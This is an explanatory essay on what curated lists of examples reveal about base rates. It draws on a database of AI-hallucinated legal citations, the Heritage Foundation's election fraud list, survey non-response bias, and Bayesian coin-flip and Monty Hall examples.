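# Estimating how common something is from examples chosen by an advocate

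## What does a list of chosen examples leave out?

A curated sample is a set of true cases that someone picked because they support a conclusion, such as a company's page of customer successes or a critic's file of the same company's failures. Even though the cases are true, the sample can give a badly wrong idea of how common such cases are, because the audience never sees the ones the chooser passed over. This is a form of selection bias where the person choosing has a stake in the answer.

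Court filings with invented citations are a convenient example. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The brief cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the judge challenged them, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Earlier that month a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint after two fabricated cases turned up in it. Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer for a submission written partly with ChatGPT, and Western Australia's Court of Appeal found that the authorities cited in one man's appeal did not exist. All four cases are in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the law lecturer Damien Charlotin began in 2025. By late November 2026 he had found 2,334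 such cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

When the database held 712 decisions, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quoted the policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn as saying the problem was "metastasizing in size". When it held more than three times as many, Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, since one is about growth and the other about size, but the entries alone don't establish either.

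### The pool and the selection rule

The pool is the set of all N candidates from which the cases could have come. The positive cases are the T members of the pool with the property in question, which here is that a party relied on material an AI system invented. The base rate is θ = T/N. The selection rule is the procedure, deliberate or not, that determines which m members of the pool the audience sees. Each member's inclusion probability is its chance of being among those m, which is a for a positive case and b for any other.

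For Charlotin's database, m is 2,334 and b is close to zero, because he includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. He also uses his judgment to include a few unconfirmed ones. The values of a, T and N are missing.

An invented citation reaches the database only if somebody notices it, the court discusses it in more than a passing remark, the decision becomes public in a searchable form, and Charlotin finds it through referrals, targeted searches or automated extraction. UNC Law Library's post *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it "somewhat chilling" that we see only the people who got caught, and only when a court reported it. *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, treats its eleven opinions as a small part of the total, since most American cases run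 in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the Westlaw research service. So a, the share of invented citations that reach the database, is below 1, probably far below, and nobody involved in these steps can measure it.

N is no easier to determine. Federal district courts received 359,059 civil cases in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Courts Play a Key Role in American Life* (2024) estimates that state courts handle about 66 million cases a year, roughly 180 times as many. Clio, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, uses a different pool. Its *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 955 American cases from Charlotin's database by the roughly 40 million cases that a commercial docket service holds from January 2023 onwards. The result is about 0.002 percent, which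 Clio calls extraordinarily rare.

Clio benefits from a small number, but it fairly notes that some bad citations go unnoticed and that the 40 million cases include those in which nobody used a chatbot. Accounting for these two facts can greatly raise the estimate. Suppose, using made-up figures, that one case in 50 involved a filing drafted with a chatbot and that courts caught and reported one bad case in 20. The same 955 cases then give a T of 19,100, an N of 800,000 and a θ of 2.4 percent, which is a thousand times Clio's figure.

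The right pool of filings depends on who is asking. A judge who wants to know how often to expect invented citations needs all filings, while a lawyer deciding whether to draft with a chatbot needs only the filings drafted with one.

### Who does the picking

Curated samples come in three main kinds, which differ in who holds the missing numbers.

A firm that showcases successes picks them from its own attempts. It ran the product, so it knows N and T or could work them out. The public sees m and learns N and T only if the firm publishes them.

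Reported failures reach a critic through an opponent who checks a citation, a judge who writes it up, and a publisher who indexes the opinion. None of them sees the whole pool of cases, so even a neutral compiler can't supply N, the size of that pool. Charlotin told Robert that he started the database to find out whether hallucinations were really an issue. His list still includes only the failures that people caught and reported, and advocates on either side can use it.

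In opposition research, someone picks a person or group and searches the record for anything bad. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with a parody of the genre, a long run of news stories about cardiologists who performed needless surgery for money, harassed their staff or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. The author then admits that he picked cardiologists almost at random, after one of them yelled at him over a late-night call. In this kind of collection, the searcher chooses the kind of misdeed as well as the cases. If the cardiologists had committed no fraud, he could have used the harassment instead. The pool of possible examples is therefore very large, because it includes every sort of misdeed by every member of the group, over as many years as the archives go back.

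### Three questions that one list has to answer

People use a single list of examples to settle whether something happens at all, how often it happens, and whether it happens more here than elsewhere. Each of these questions needs different evidence.

One genuine example is enough to prove that something happens, however the advocate found it. *Mata v. Avianca* proves that lawyers have filed citations invented by a chatbot, and the other 2,333 entries aren't needed to show that. Because the example must be genuine, one confirmed case is better evidence that something happens than dozens of suspected ones. The English barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British collection that reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) warns that it mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents, so inclusion does not establish that anyone used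 AI.

The rate needs T and N, or enough knowledge of the selection rule to estimate their ratio. A list of positive cases supplies neither.

Comparing two groups requires a rate for each, or at least good reason to think that the selection rule treated both alike. In Lee's collection, 64 percent of entries involve people who represented themselves (a category in which he includes lawyers acting for themselves and unrepresented companies), and 18 percent involve lawyers or law-firm teams. UNC Law Library reported that the American split in Charlotin's data was about 60 to 40 in June 2026. Lee says that his figures describe the collection and do not establish comparative rates, so he does not conclude that people without lawyers are the worse offenders. To compare rates, he would need to know how many filings each group drafted with AI, and how likely a false citation from each was to be caught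 and written up. Opponents may check a self-represented person's brief more closely than a lawyer's, and judges may be more willing to write at length about a lawyer. Either habit would shift the split even if both groups behaved the same way.

A list restricted to AI errors also leaves out earlier errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect false citations, reports that its checking agent found several citation errors in briefs from before language models existed. Without such errors for comparison, the list can't show how much worse AI has made things. Trends within a list are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He may well be right, but the count would also fall if courts had tired of writing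 about the subject, or if recent decisions were slow to reach him.

### Why a longer list does not help

Asking for more examples resolves doubts about a list if the examples are sampled at random. Every member of the pool then has the same inclusion probability, so a = b, and the share of positive cases in the sample approaches θ as the sample grows.

In a curated sample, the share of positive cases settles at a value other than θ, their share of the pool. The selection ratio λ = a/b is how many times as likely a positive case is to be shown as any other case. If a pool of 10,000 has 100 positive cases, θ is 1 percent. A rule that shows a positive case half the time and any other case one time in 200 has a λ of 100. On average, the list will hold 50 positive cases and 49.5 others, so about half of it will be positive. With a pool ten times as large and the same θ, the list grows to about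 995 cases, and about half are still positive. An advocate who shows only positive cases has b = 0, so the share is 100 percent for any θ above zero. Slate Star Codex points out that if one in a thousand of China's billion-plus people is a robber, someone who dislikes the Chinese can produce a million true examples without showing anything about the Chinese in particular.

Surveys offer a rare chance to measure how far an unrepresentative sample can mislead, because the true figure sometimes comes out later. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey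 with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited much more carefully, was off by about 4 points. In April, the Facebook survey had been no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

Their explanation rests on an exact identity. For a survey of n people from a population of N,

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the answer in the population and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With some 255 million American adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32. For a yes-or-no question on which people split fairly evenly, σ is about 0.5. A correlation of only 0.01 then produces an error of 16 points.

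If λ stays fixed, a bigger sample doesn't reduce the error until the rule runs out of positive cases to show. The square root shrinks as n grows, but ρ rises to match. The stated margin of error still shrinks, so a bigger sample gives more confidence in the same wrong number. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that the pattern recurred in polling for the 2024 US presidential election, where the states with bigger samples had bigger errors in predicting Donald Trump's vote share. Nobody was choosing respondents in these surveys to make a case, and an advocate who picks only favourable examples applies a far stronger filter than a correlation of 0.01.

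### Odds and the clever arguer

Evidence too weak to establish a rate can still shift a belief, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. The prior odds compare how probable two hypotheses are before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

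In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) describes a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a test that comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy. The prior odds of sickness are 1:4 and the likelihood ratio is 90:30, or 3. After a positive test the odds are 3:4, a probability of about 43 percent, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy. A likelihood ratio of 1 would have left the odds unchanged. Even with a high likelihood ratio, a rare condition can remain unlikely. In a course example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds of a 1-in-15,000 condition only to about 1 in 1,500.

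The rule seems to run into trouble when somebody else chooses the evidence. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, exactly one of which contains a diamond. Various signs give imperfect evidence of which one it is. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to carry a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer first writes the conclusion, that box B contains the diamond, at the bottom of a sheet of paper. The arguer then fills the space above with signs that favour B (it has a blue stamp, it is lighter, box A is shiny) and leaves out those that favour A.

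Yudkowsky argues that the written conclusion is evidence about which box's owner bid higher, and about which box holds the diamond only to the extent that the bidding happened to match the diamond's location. The arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were, whereas the probability written by a curious person who first listed the signs on both boxes would have depended on those signs.

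That deals with the conclusion at the bottom of the page, but not with the true statements above it. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky (2007) supposes that the listener can't inspect the boxes and that the law forbids the arguer to lie. Suppose also that the arguer reports ten independent signs, each twice as probable if the diamond is in B as if it is in A. A listener who starts from even odds and multiplies the ten ratios of 2 gets 1,024 to 1 in favour of B. If the owner of A had paid more, the arguer might have found ten equally good signs for A on the same boxes, without lying, and the same listener would have got 1,024 to 1 in favour of A.

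Ignoring the statements is no better. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using an opponent's selectiveness as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome evidence, since a blue stamp on box B is still evidence. Each true statement ought to count for something, but an arguer with enough signs to choose from should not be able to make a listener believe whatever the higher bidder wants.

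## What does a list prove once the size of the pool is known?

If the audience knows how many candidates the cases came from, a set of true cases puts a floor under the base rate, however the advocate found them. The proof is short. Suppose the m cases are genuine, all different and all members of the pool. They are then among its T positive cases, so T is at least m, and dividing by N gives

θ = T/N ≥ m/N

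The lower bound m/N doesn't depend on the inclusion probabilities a and b, so it holds however the cases were selected. An advocate who spent ten years looking for 50 cases has proved the same lower bound as a clerk who came across the same 50 by accident. Neither has proved an upper bound below 1, since the other N − m candidates might all be positive too. Statisticians call θ partially identified because the data and the assumptions confine it to a range, here from m/N to 1, without fixing its value.

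Without N, the floor sinks to "more than zero". Even a million cases could come from a pool so large that m/N is negligible.

Any number that N surely doesn't exceed can stand in for N, because too large a denominator only makes the floor lower than it could be. Clio's 0.002 percent is a poor estimate of the rate, but it is a sound floor if the 955 cases with invented citations are among the 40 million that Clio divided by. The same 955 also belong to the smaller pool of cases in which somebody used a chatbot, so the floor for that pool is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

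### Cardiologists and robbers

The opening of Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex parody about cardiologists gives many numbers, but not the total number of cardiologists. One Maryland cardiologist performed more than 500 needless operations and another performed 25. A Californian performed several hundred, eleven cardiologists in Kentucky did much the same, and one in Michigan performed $4 million worth. A cardiologist in Los Angeles had to pay $200,000 for groping a technician. In all, the opening mentions about 35 cardiologists. If there were 30,000 (a round figure for illustration), 35 cases would mean that at least roughly 0.1 percent of cardiologists had done something like this.

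Alexander credits Alyssa Vance with the name "Chinese robber fallacy", for using a generic problem to attack one group when other groups have it just as much. An advocate who lists every one of the million robbers in his example has proved a floor of 0.1 percent. That is about what the 35 cardiologists prove with a pool of 30,000, although reciting the robbers at one every ten seconds, twelve hours a day, would take nearly eight months. (The post says four, which would mean reciting day and night.)

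News about murder works the same way. A post on the economics site Econlib (2015) puts the world total at roughly 400,000 murders a year, or more than 1,000 a day. A broadcaster could report a different murder every two minutes, all year, even though only about one in 18,000 of the world's roughly 7.4 billion people was murdered each year.

### Past attempts and the next attempt

The floor m/N applies to the share of a finite pool, but the audience often wants to know how likely a repeatable process is to succeed next time.

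Suppose a firm shows one success and admits to 100 attempts. At least 1 percent of those attempts succeeded, and no statistics are needed to say so. A customer who is about to make attempt number 101 cares about p, the probability that any one attempt succeeds, and the firm may simply have been lucky. If the attempts are independent and share the same p, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

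1 − (1 − p)^100

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 5 percent when p = 1 − 0.95^(1/100), which is about 0.0005, or 1 in 1,950. By the usual 5 percent convention, one success in 100 tries is therefore compatible with a true rate near 1 in 2,000, about a twentieth of the 1 percent minimum success rate among the attempts made. The gap narrows proportionally with more successes. Ten successes in 100 attempts mean that at least 10 percent of the attempts succeeded, and the corresponding lower limit for p is about 5.5 percent.

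This calculation holds even when a firm chooses which results to show. A truthful firm can show m successes only if it had at least m, so the chance of seeing m successes is never greater than the chance that m or more occurred. The calculation fails if the count of attempts is incomplete. If 20 firms each made 100 attempts and only the lucky one advertised, N is 2,000, and the limit for p drops to about 1 in 39,000.

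### What belongs in the count, and what to divide by

False cases, duplicates and cases from outside the pool have to be removed from the count. One of Alexander's cardiologists, in Florida, had been falsely accused by a feuding colleague. Another was an Australian fighting extradition to Uganda, who is outside the pool of American cardiologists and whose guilt no court had established. Removing these two hardly changes the floor.

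Removing the errors from a list produced by a database match can shrink it enormously. In *Fact-checking the Trump administration’s count of 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls*, Sherman and Jacobson (2026) recall that Florida officials drew up a list of about 180,000 possible noncitizens in 2012. After checking it, the officials cut it to about 2,600 names, then 198, then 85. A minimum estimate based on the first list would have been about 2,000 times too high.

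The figure in the article's title comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which announced in July 2026 that it had found over 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls of four states. It didn't explain its method, and its letters to the states used the words "may be as many as". Until somebody checks the names, the figure can't establish a minimum. Earlier federal leads proved unreliable. *Inside Trump's failed hunt for noncitizen voters* (Elkind, Fifield and colleagues, 2026) describes agents working through tens of thousands of these leads. In one Minnesota county, the agents demanded the voting histories of 13 people, only six of whom lived there. Between January 2025 and May 2026, prosecutors nationwide received fewer than 150 referrals of alleged noncitizen voters and charged 41 people.

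Even with an accurate count, the floor depends on the unit. The Maryland cardiologist with 500 needless operations is one case in a pool of cardiologists but 500 cases in a pool of operations. The floor can also be stated per year of practice. If the 35 cases had accumulated over 20 years, the 30,000 imaginary cardiologists would have worked 600,000 person-years (ignoring those who joined or retired), and the floor would be one case per 17,000 person-years. That rate describes the same cases as "one cardiologist in 900", so an advocate can choose whichever sounds better.

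Alexander uses police brutality to test how much the size of the pool matters. He supposes that he can recall one horrible story a week, and that fifty more incidents go unreported for each one he hears about. He doesn't work out the total, which is 2,652 incidents a year. He then tells the reader that there are 100,000 police officers in the United States, retracts this in favour of 500,000, and then suggests a million, five million and ten million. Across these figures, the rate falls from 2.7 incidents per hundred officers a year to 2.7 per ten thousand. He never gives the real number of officers, and a reader who had formed a view on police brutality without knowing it has reason to be embarrassed. Only 52 of the 2,652 incidents are evidence. The rest come from his guess about unreported incidents, so they can't count towards a minimum.

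### Comparing one group with another

A floor for one group doesn't show how that group compares with another. If an advocate has searched group A and ignored group B, the floor for A is m/N and the floor for B is zero, but B's true rate may still be higher. To rule that out using only the floor for A, the advocate would need a ceiling for B below that floor, which requires a thorough search of B.

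An equal search of both groups is often easier to arrange. On average, a search that finds a positive case with probability a turns up aT cases, or aθ per member of the pool. For two groups,

(share found in A) / (share found in B) = (a for A / a for B) × (θ for A / θ for B)

If a is the same for both groups, it cancels, and the ratio is correct even if the search missed nearly everything in both. If the advocate looked twice as hard at A, then A appears twice as bad even if the two groups are identical.

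Alexander responds to stories of harassment in Silicon Valley by asking whether the rate there is higher than in similar industries. He also makes comparisons over time. In 2015, 58 percent of likely voters told the pollster Rasmussen that there was a "war on police". According to the figures he cites, that year was on track to have fewer officers shot dead than any year since 1887 except 2013. The stories of murdered officers were true, but nobody had searched earlier years for similar stories.

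### The Heritage Foundation's election fraud list

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favours stricter voting laws, publishes a list of American election fraud cases that had grown to 1,600 by late 2025. Its staff search the record for misconduct by voters, officials and campaigns of any party to show that the system is lax, and the list's standard of proof is high. The foundation's *A Sampling of Election Fraud Cases from Across the Country* (2019) contains 1,176 cases, of which 1,018 were criminal convictions. The rest were civil penalties, findings by courts or officials, and diversion programmes, which let a defendant avoid a conviction.

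The Heritage Foundation's *About The Election Fraud Database* calls the database a sampling that is neither exhaustive nor comprehensive. It says that "nobody really knows the extent of election fraud, including us," and warns that "you don't find what you don't look for."

In 2017, when the list had 1,071 entries, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that opposes many such voting laws, reviewed each case. Its analysis, *Heritage Fraud Database*, compared the entries with more than 3 billion votes cast in federal elections alone over the same decades. That gives a minimum rate of about one case per 2.8 million votes. The minimum is lower if the total includes state and local votes, as it should, because the list covers those elections too.

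The count needed correcting. The Brennan Center found five duplicates and a case from 1948. At least a quarter of the cases involved no ineligible person voting or trying to vote. Among them were 56 cases of ballot petitions with forged signatures or other false information, which don't belong in a pool of votes. The 55 cases of vote buying are harder to classify. Snead (2017), in *Brennan Center’s Attacks on Heritage Voter Fraud Database Are Baseless*, objects that most Americans would consider vote buying a blatant example of election fraud. He is surely right, but the presidential commission using the list had been set up to study ineligible voting, and for that purpose the cases don't count. Counting cases can also understate the number of illegal votes, because one offender can cast several. Snead mentions an Ohio poll worker who voted twice in 2012 and in other people's names in three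 more elections.

None of this moves the floor far from one in a few million. The quarrel is over what to make of it. The Brennan Center took the small number as evidence against widespread fraud. Brookings' *How widespread is election fraud in the United States?* (2024) did the same with Arizona, where the list had 36 cases from 36 elections and 42.6 million ballots, and reported the quotient, 0.0000845 percent, as the percentage of fraudulent votes. Both treat m/N as if it were θ, which is correct only if the list contains every fraudulent vote. (With elections as the denominator, incidentally, the same 36 cases come to one per election.)

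Snead replies that the list is "the bottom floor of possible fraud, not the ceiling". A case gets in only if somebody detects it, the authorities act on it, the result proves it incontrovertibly, the media cover it and Heritage staff find the coverage. If half the cases dropped out at each of the five steps (a made-up figure), the list would hold one case in 32, and its 1,071 entries would mean about one fraud per 87,000 votes.

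His logic is right, and noncitizen voting shows how far below the true number such a floor can be. Axios' *ICE obtains local voter files* (2026) reports 100 documented cases of it on the Heritage list for the years 1982 to 2025. A software error in New Jersey registered some 6,600 people who had identified themselves as noncitizens. Fewer than 400 of them voted, according to Axios' *N.J. removes noncitizens from voter rolls after finding software glitch* (2026). If the true figure is close to 400, that one error led to about four times as many noncitizen voters as the list has for the whole country over more than four decades. Few of them may have meant to break the law, so most might never qualify for a list of proven fraud, but they still count in an estimate of how often noncitizens vote.

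However, Snead claims more than a minimum when he writes that fraudsters "often" exploit the system's vulnerabilities. "Often" is a claim about the rate, and his own account of the five steps explains why the list can't support it.

### Starting from the ballots

The Associated Press started with the whole pool, the 25.5 million presidential ballots cast in 2020 in the six states whose results Donald Trump disputed. Its reporters asked roughly 340 local election offices for every potential case of fraud found in their reviews, though in Wisconsin they worked mainly from a state report. *AP review finds far too little vote fraud to tip 2020 election* (2021) reports fewer than 475 cases, and *AP investigation undercuts election fraud claims* gives the exact count, 473.

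Officials in some states have made similar checks for noncitizens. Iowa found 35 noncitizen votes among nearly 1.7 million in 2024, and a Georgia audit found 20 potential noncitizens among 8.2 million registered voters, according to Michigan Public (2025). The comparison below includes only the counts that use votes as the denominator.

| What the count contains | Pool | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,071 entries on the Heritage list in 2017 | More than 3 billion federal votes | Below 1 in 2.8 million |
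| 36 Heritage entries for Arizona (Brookings) | 42.6 million ballots over 25 years | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 9 people charged in Arizona by late 2021 (Associated Press) | 3.4 million votes in 2020 | 1 in 380,000 |
| 473 suspected cases in six states (Associated Press) | 25.5 million ballots in 2020 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 35 noncitizen votes in Iowa (Michigan Public) | 1.7 million votes in 2024 | 1 in 49,000 |
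| 198 suspected cases in Arizona (Associated Press) | 3.4 million votes in 2020 | 1 in 17,000 |

In Arizona, the search that started from the ballots found suspected cases at about 70 times the rate Brookings had computed from the Heritage list. Suspicion is a looser standard than proof, which accounts for some of the gap. Local officials in Georgia attributed 31 of their 64 cases to administrative errors or other mistakes, and Wisconsin's prosecutors declined to bring charges in 26 of 31. In Michigan, most of the 56 cases came from two people suspected of sending in about 50 fraudulent requests for absentee ballots, so a count of people there would be far smaller. But even counting only the nine people charged in Arizona over one election gives three times the Heritage rate.

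The true number of frauds could be lower than 473, because many of the cases were not fraud, or higher, because local officials can't refer a fraud they failed to notice. The count still helps show how much hidden fraud a given claim requires. Joe Biden's combined margin in the six states was 311,257 votes, about 660 times the number of suspected cases. In Arizona, the 198 suspected cases equalled 1.9 percent of the margin, so hidden fraudulent votes for Biden would have had to outnumber suspected cases by about 50 to one to change the result there. Snead's statement that most fraud goes undetected requires only slightly more undetected cases than detected ones, so even if it is true, it gives no reason to think that fraud decided the 2020 election. The suspected cases also didn't all favour Biden, and in most of them election workers pulled the ballot before it was counted.

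Angel, Katz and Wright (2025), in *Mail voting in the US*, tested the Heritage list in another way. They counted between six and 46 cases of mail voting fraud in each general election from 2016 to 2022, an average of about four per 10 million mail votes. They compared this with a larger collection covering 2000 to 2012, which News21, a reporting project staffed largely by students, had assembled after sending more than 2,000 public-records requests. Treating all of the voting fraud in that collection as mail fraud, they got 25 cases per 10 million mail votes, about six times as many. They conclude that gaps in the Heritage list didn't distort their finding much. That is reasonable for fraud that somebody caught and recorded, but both collections omit fraud that nobody noticed, so their agreement isn't evidence of how common it is.

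They also write that the proportions in the Heritage data are informative whether or not the list is complete, and that states which mail every voter a ballot have the least fraud relative to mail votes. That comparison works only if both kinds of state were searched equally thoroughly, which they don't establish. The list has at least one extreme example of unequal searching. Of the 749 distinct cases that the Brennan Center counted, 114 came from a single election in Minnesota in 2008, after local prosecutors had thoroughly investigated claims of misconduct. All 114 involved people who were ineligible because of past convictions, and the list had only three more such cases from Minnesota in later years. The Brennan Center credits reforms for the drop, though less scrutiny could also have produced it. NPR's *Despite grand claims, a new report shows noncitizen voting hasn’t materialized*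 describes a review of state disclosures about noncitizen voting that found the same unevenness across the country, with some states auditing their entire rolls and many publishing nothing.

Defenders of the list have a better argument when they use contests instead of votes as the denominator. In *No One Knows Full Extent of Election Fraud*, Malcolm (2021) replied to a columnist who had called 17 Missouri cases "measly" compared with the number of registered voters. He pointed to North Carolina's 9th Congressional District, where fraud led authorities to overturn the 2018 election, and to a 2020 city council race in Paterson, New Jersey. A few hundred votes can decide a council race, even though they are a tiny share of billions. These cases also refute one of the takeaways at the top of the Brookings article, that ballot fraud has never altered an election outcome in the United States,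 unless "altered" excludes results that the authorities later threw out.

The list's most direct evidence about undetected fraud comes from a test rather than a real fraud case. In an investigation dated 2014 on the list, New York City agents posed as ineligible or dead voters and were able to vote in 61 of 63 attempts, according to Snead. Because the total number of attempts is known, the result suggests that poll workers there would have missed nearly all such impostors. But the city chose how many agents to send, so the result doesn't show how many other people tried to vote this way.

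## Why can the same list support opposite conclusions?

A list of m examples from a population of N shows that the rate is at least m/N, however the examples were selected. Any more precise estimate depends on the selection rule, so two people who assume different rules can both reason correctly from the same list and reach opposite conclusions. Brookings and Snead disagreed about the Heritage Foundation's fraud list partly because Brookings read it as complete and Snead read it as what was left after heavy filtering.

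Bayes' rule can account for how cases were selected if the listener updates on the fact that someone showed them, and not only on the cases themselves. As Yudkowsky writes in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, "the spoken sentence is not the fact itself". His example is the Monty Hall problem. A player picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000. The host then opens door 2, and the room behind it is empty. The same empty room supports different conclusions depending on the host's rule for opening doors. If the host always opens an empty room that the player didn't pick (choosing at random when there are two), the money is behind door 3 with probability 2/3, and the player should switch. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If the host opens a door only when the player has already picked the money, the player should stay with door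 1.

### Three heads from ten flips

Yudkowsky also proposed a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully announces that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), Zack Davis calculates the probability that the coin favours heads under two different rules for choosing which flips to report, and gets 0.89 and 0.06.

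Both numbers come from one formula. The probability of the announcement, given one of the two coins, is

P(announcement | coin) = Σ P(all outcomes | coin) × P(announcement | all outcomes, rule)

where the sum runs over every way the unseen flips could have landed. The first factor describes the coin and the second describes the reporter. *Missing Information and Selection Effects*, a set of teaching notes, splits the likelihood of any incomplete data set in the same way, into the probability of the complete data and the probability that these particular items are the visible ones.

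Suppose the reporter had decided beforehand to read out flips 4, 6 and 9. The other seven flips could not have changed the announcement, so the second factor is always 1. The probabilities of the unseen flips then add up to 1 and drop out. That leaves (2/3)³ against (1/3)³, or 8 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.89 that the coin favours heads.

Now suppose the reporter reads out every head and no tails. The seven unseen outcomes must then all be tails. Each of the three heads doubles the odds and each of the seven tails halves them, so the odds are 1 to 16 and the probability is 0.06.

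An advocate with room for three examples might instead show three heads picked at random, and say nothing if there are fewer than three. The other seven flips could then be any mixture of heads and tails. The chance of a given announcement is proportional to the chance that ten flips contain at least three heads, which is 99.7 percent for the coin that favours heads and 70.1 percent for the other. The ratio is only 1.42, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.59.

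The table shows how the answers change if the reporter again announces three heads but made a different number of flips.

| Reporter's rule | 3 flips | 10 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read out three flips chosen beforehand | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Read out every head and no tails | 0.89 | 0.06 | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Show three heads if there are that many | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The size of the pool makes no difference when the reporter chose which flips to report before seeing the results, which is why a pollster who samples at random needn't worry much about how big the country is. If the reporter instead reads out every head, and there are three, the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin are 2^(6−n) to 1 for n flips. Three heads therefore favour that coin if there were fewer than six flips and count against it if there were more. Charlotin's database of invented citations would be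 evidence of this second kind if it missed none.

A company's page of customer successes is most like the rule of showing three heads if possible. Either coin is practically certain to land heads at least three times in 100 flips, so the announcement can't help to tell them apart. It can still rule out a much worse coin. A coin that landed heads once in a thousand flips would produce at least three heads in 100 flips only about 0.015 percent of the time, so the announcement favours either of the first two coins over it by more than 6,000 to 1. A page of successes is therefore much more useful for excluding tiny success rates than for distinguishing mediocre rates from good ones.

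Small details of the rule can also matter. If the reporter shows the first three heads instead of three random ones, a listener who hears "4, 6 and 9" knows that flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were tails. The odds become 8 to 64, and the probability falls from 0.59 to 0.11. A listener who hears only "three heads", without the flip numbers, can't make this inference.

### Taking the shown cases at face value

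The statisticians Philip Dawid and James Dickey asked in 1977 when a reader can take selectively reported data at face value, that is, compute the likelihood from the shown outcomes and ignore the selection. The formula above suggests the main condition, which is that the rule would have led to this announcement with the same probability however the unseen outcomes had turned out. The second factor is then a constant that multiplies the likelihood of every hypothesis equally, so it cancels. Selection that meets this condition is ignorable. The rule itself must also carry no information about the quantity of interest. If a reporter chose the flips beforehand, but chose three flips for a heads-biased coin and four for the other, the length of the list would reveal which coin it was.

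The reporter can meet the condition and still respond to the outcomes. Suppose the reporter reads out every flip in order, tails included, and stops as soon as heads lead by three. The listener can take this sequence at face value, even though the reporter stops at the most flattering moment, because the decision to stop depends only on flips the listener has heard. A lead of three gives odds of 8 to 1 that the coin is biased toward heads. These odds are correct because a heads-biased coin is certain to reach that lead eventually, while a tails-biased coin reaches it only one time in eight.

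The same idea appears in the statistics of missing data, where Donald Rubin called it "missing at random" in 1976. The name is misleading because the gaps can follow a pattern. In a survey that records everyone's age, older people may refuse to state their income more often than younger people. The incomes are still missing at random if, among people of the same age, refusal doesn't depend on income.

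Statisticians have used Rubin's term "missing at random" in two senses, which Seaman, Galati and colleagues set out to separate in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (2013). Data are "realised" missing at random if the probability of the gaps that occurred doesn't depend on the missing values. They are "everywhere" missing at random if this is true of every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. Seaman and colleagues describe a disagreement between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, over a data set in which a variable could have gone missing but didn't. Heitjan, using the first definition, said the data were missing at random, while Diggle, using the second, said they weren't, because the chance of observing the variable depended on its value.

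In the first column of the coin table, for example, the reporter who reads out only heads follows a biased rule, but all three flips came up heads, so the reporter had no tails to leave out and the answer is 0.89 under every rule. A Bayesian listener needs only the realised condition, because the calculation uses only the announcement the reporter actually made. So a biased source can produce an unbiased list, if the listener knows that the list is complete.

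Curated samples usually fail even the realised condition. *Coping with Selection Effects* (2019), a primer on regression, calls it "generically violated" in problems with truncated data. KIPAC's *Missing Information, Missing Data, and Selection Effects*, lecture notes from an astrophysics institute, explains that data are truncated when an astronomer doesn't know that the unseen sources exist, or how many there are. This differs from knowing that a source exists but being unable to measure its brightness. In the coin example, truncation means not knowing how many flips there were.

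The listener then has to average over the possible numbers of flips. Suppose the reporter announces every head, without saying which flips they came from, and is equally likely to have made 3, 10 or 100 flips. If the reporter announces three heads, the probabilities for the three cases are 0.89, 0.06 and zero, and their plain average is 0.32. The correct answer is 0.51, because the announcement is also evidence about the number of flips. Averaged over the two coins, exactly three heads turn up 17 percent of the time in three flips and 14 percent in ten, but practically never in 100. The listener can therefore practically rule out 100 flips, which leaves three flips, favoring the coin biased toward heads, and ten, favoring the coin biased toward tails.

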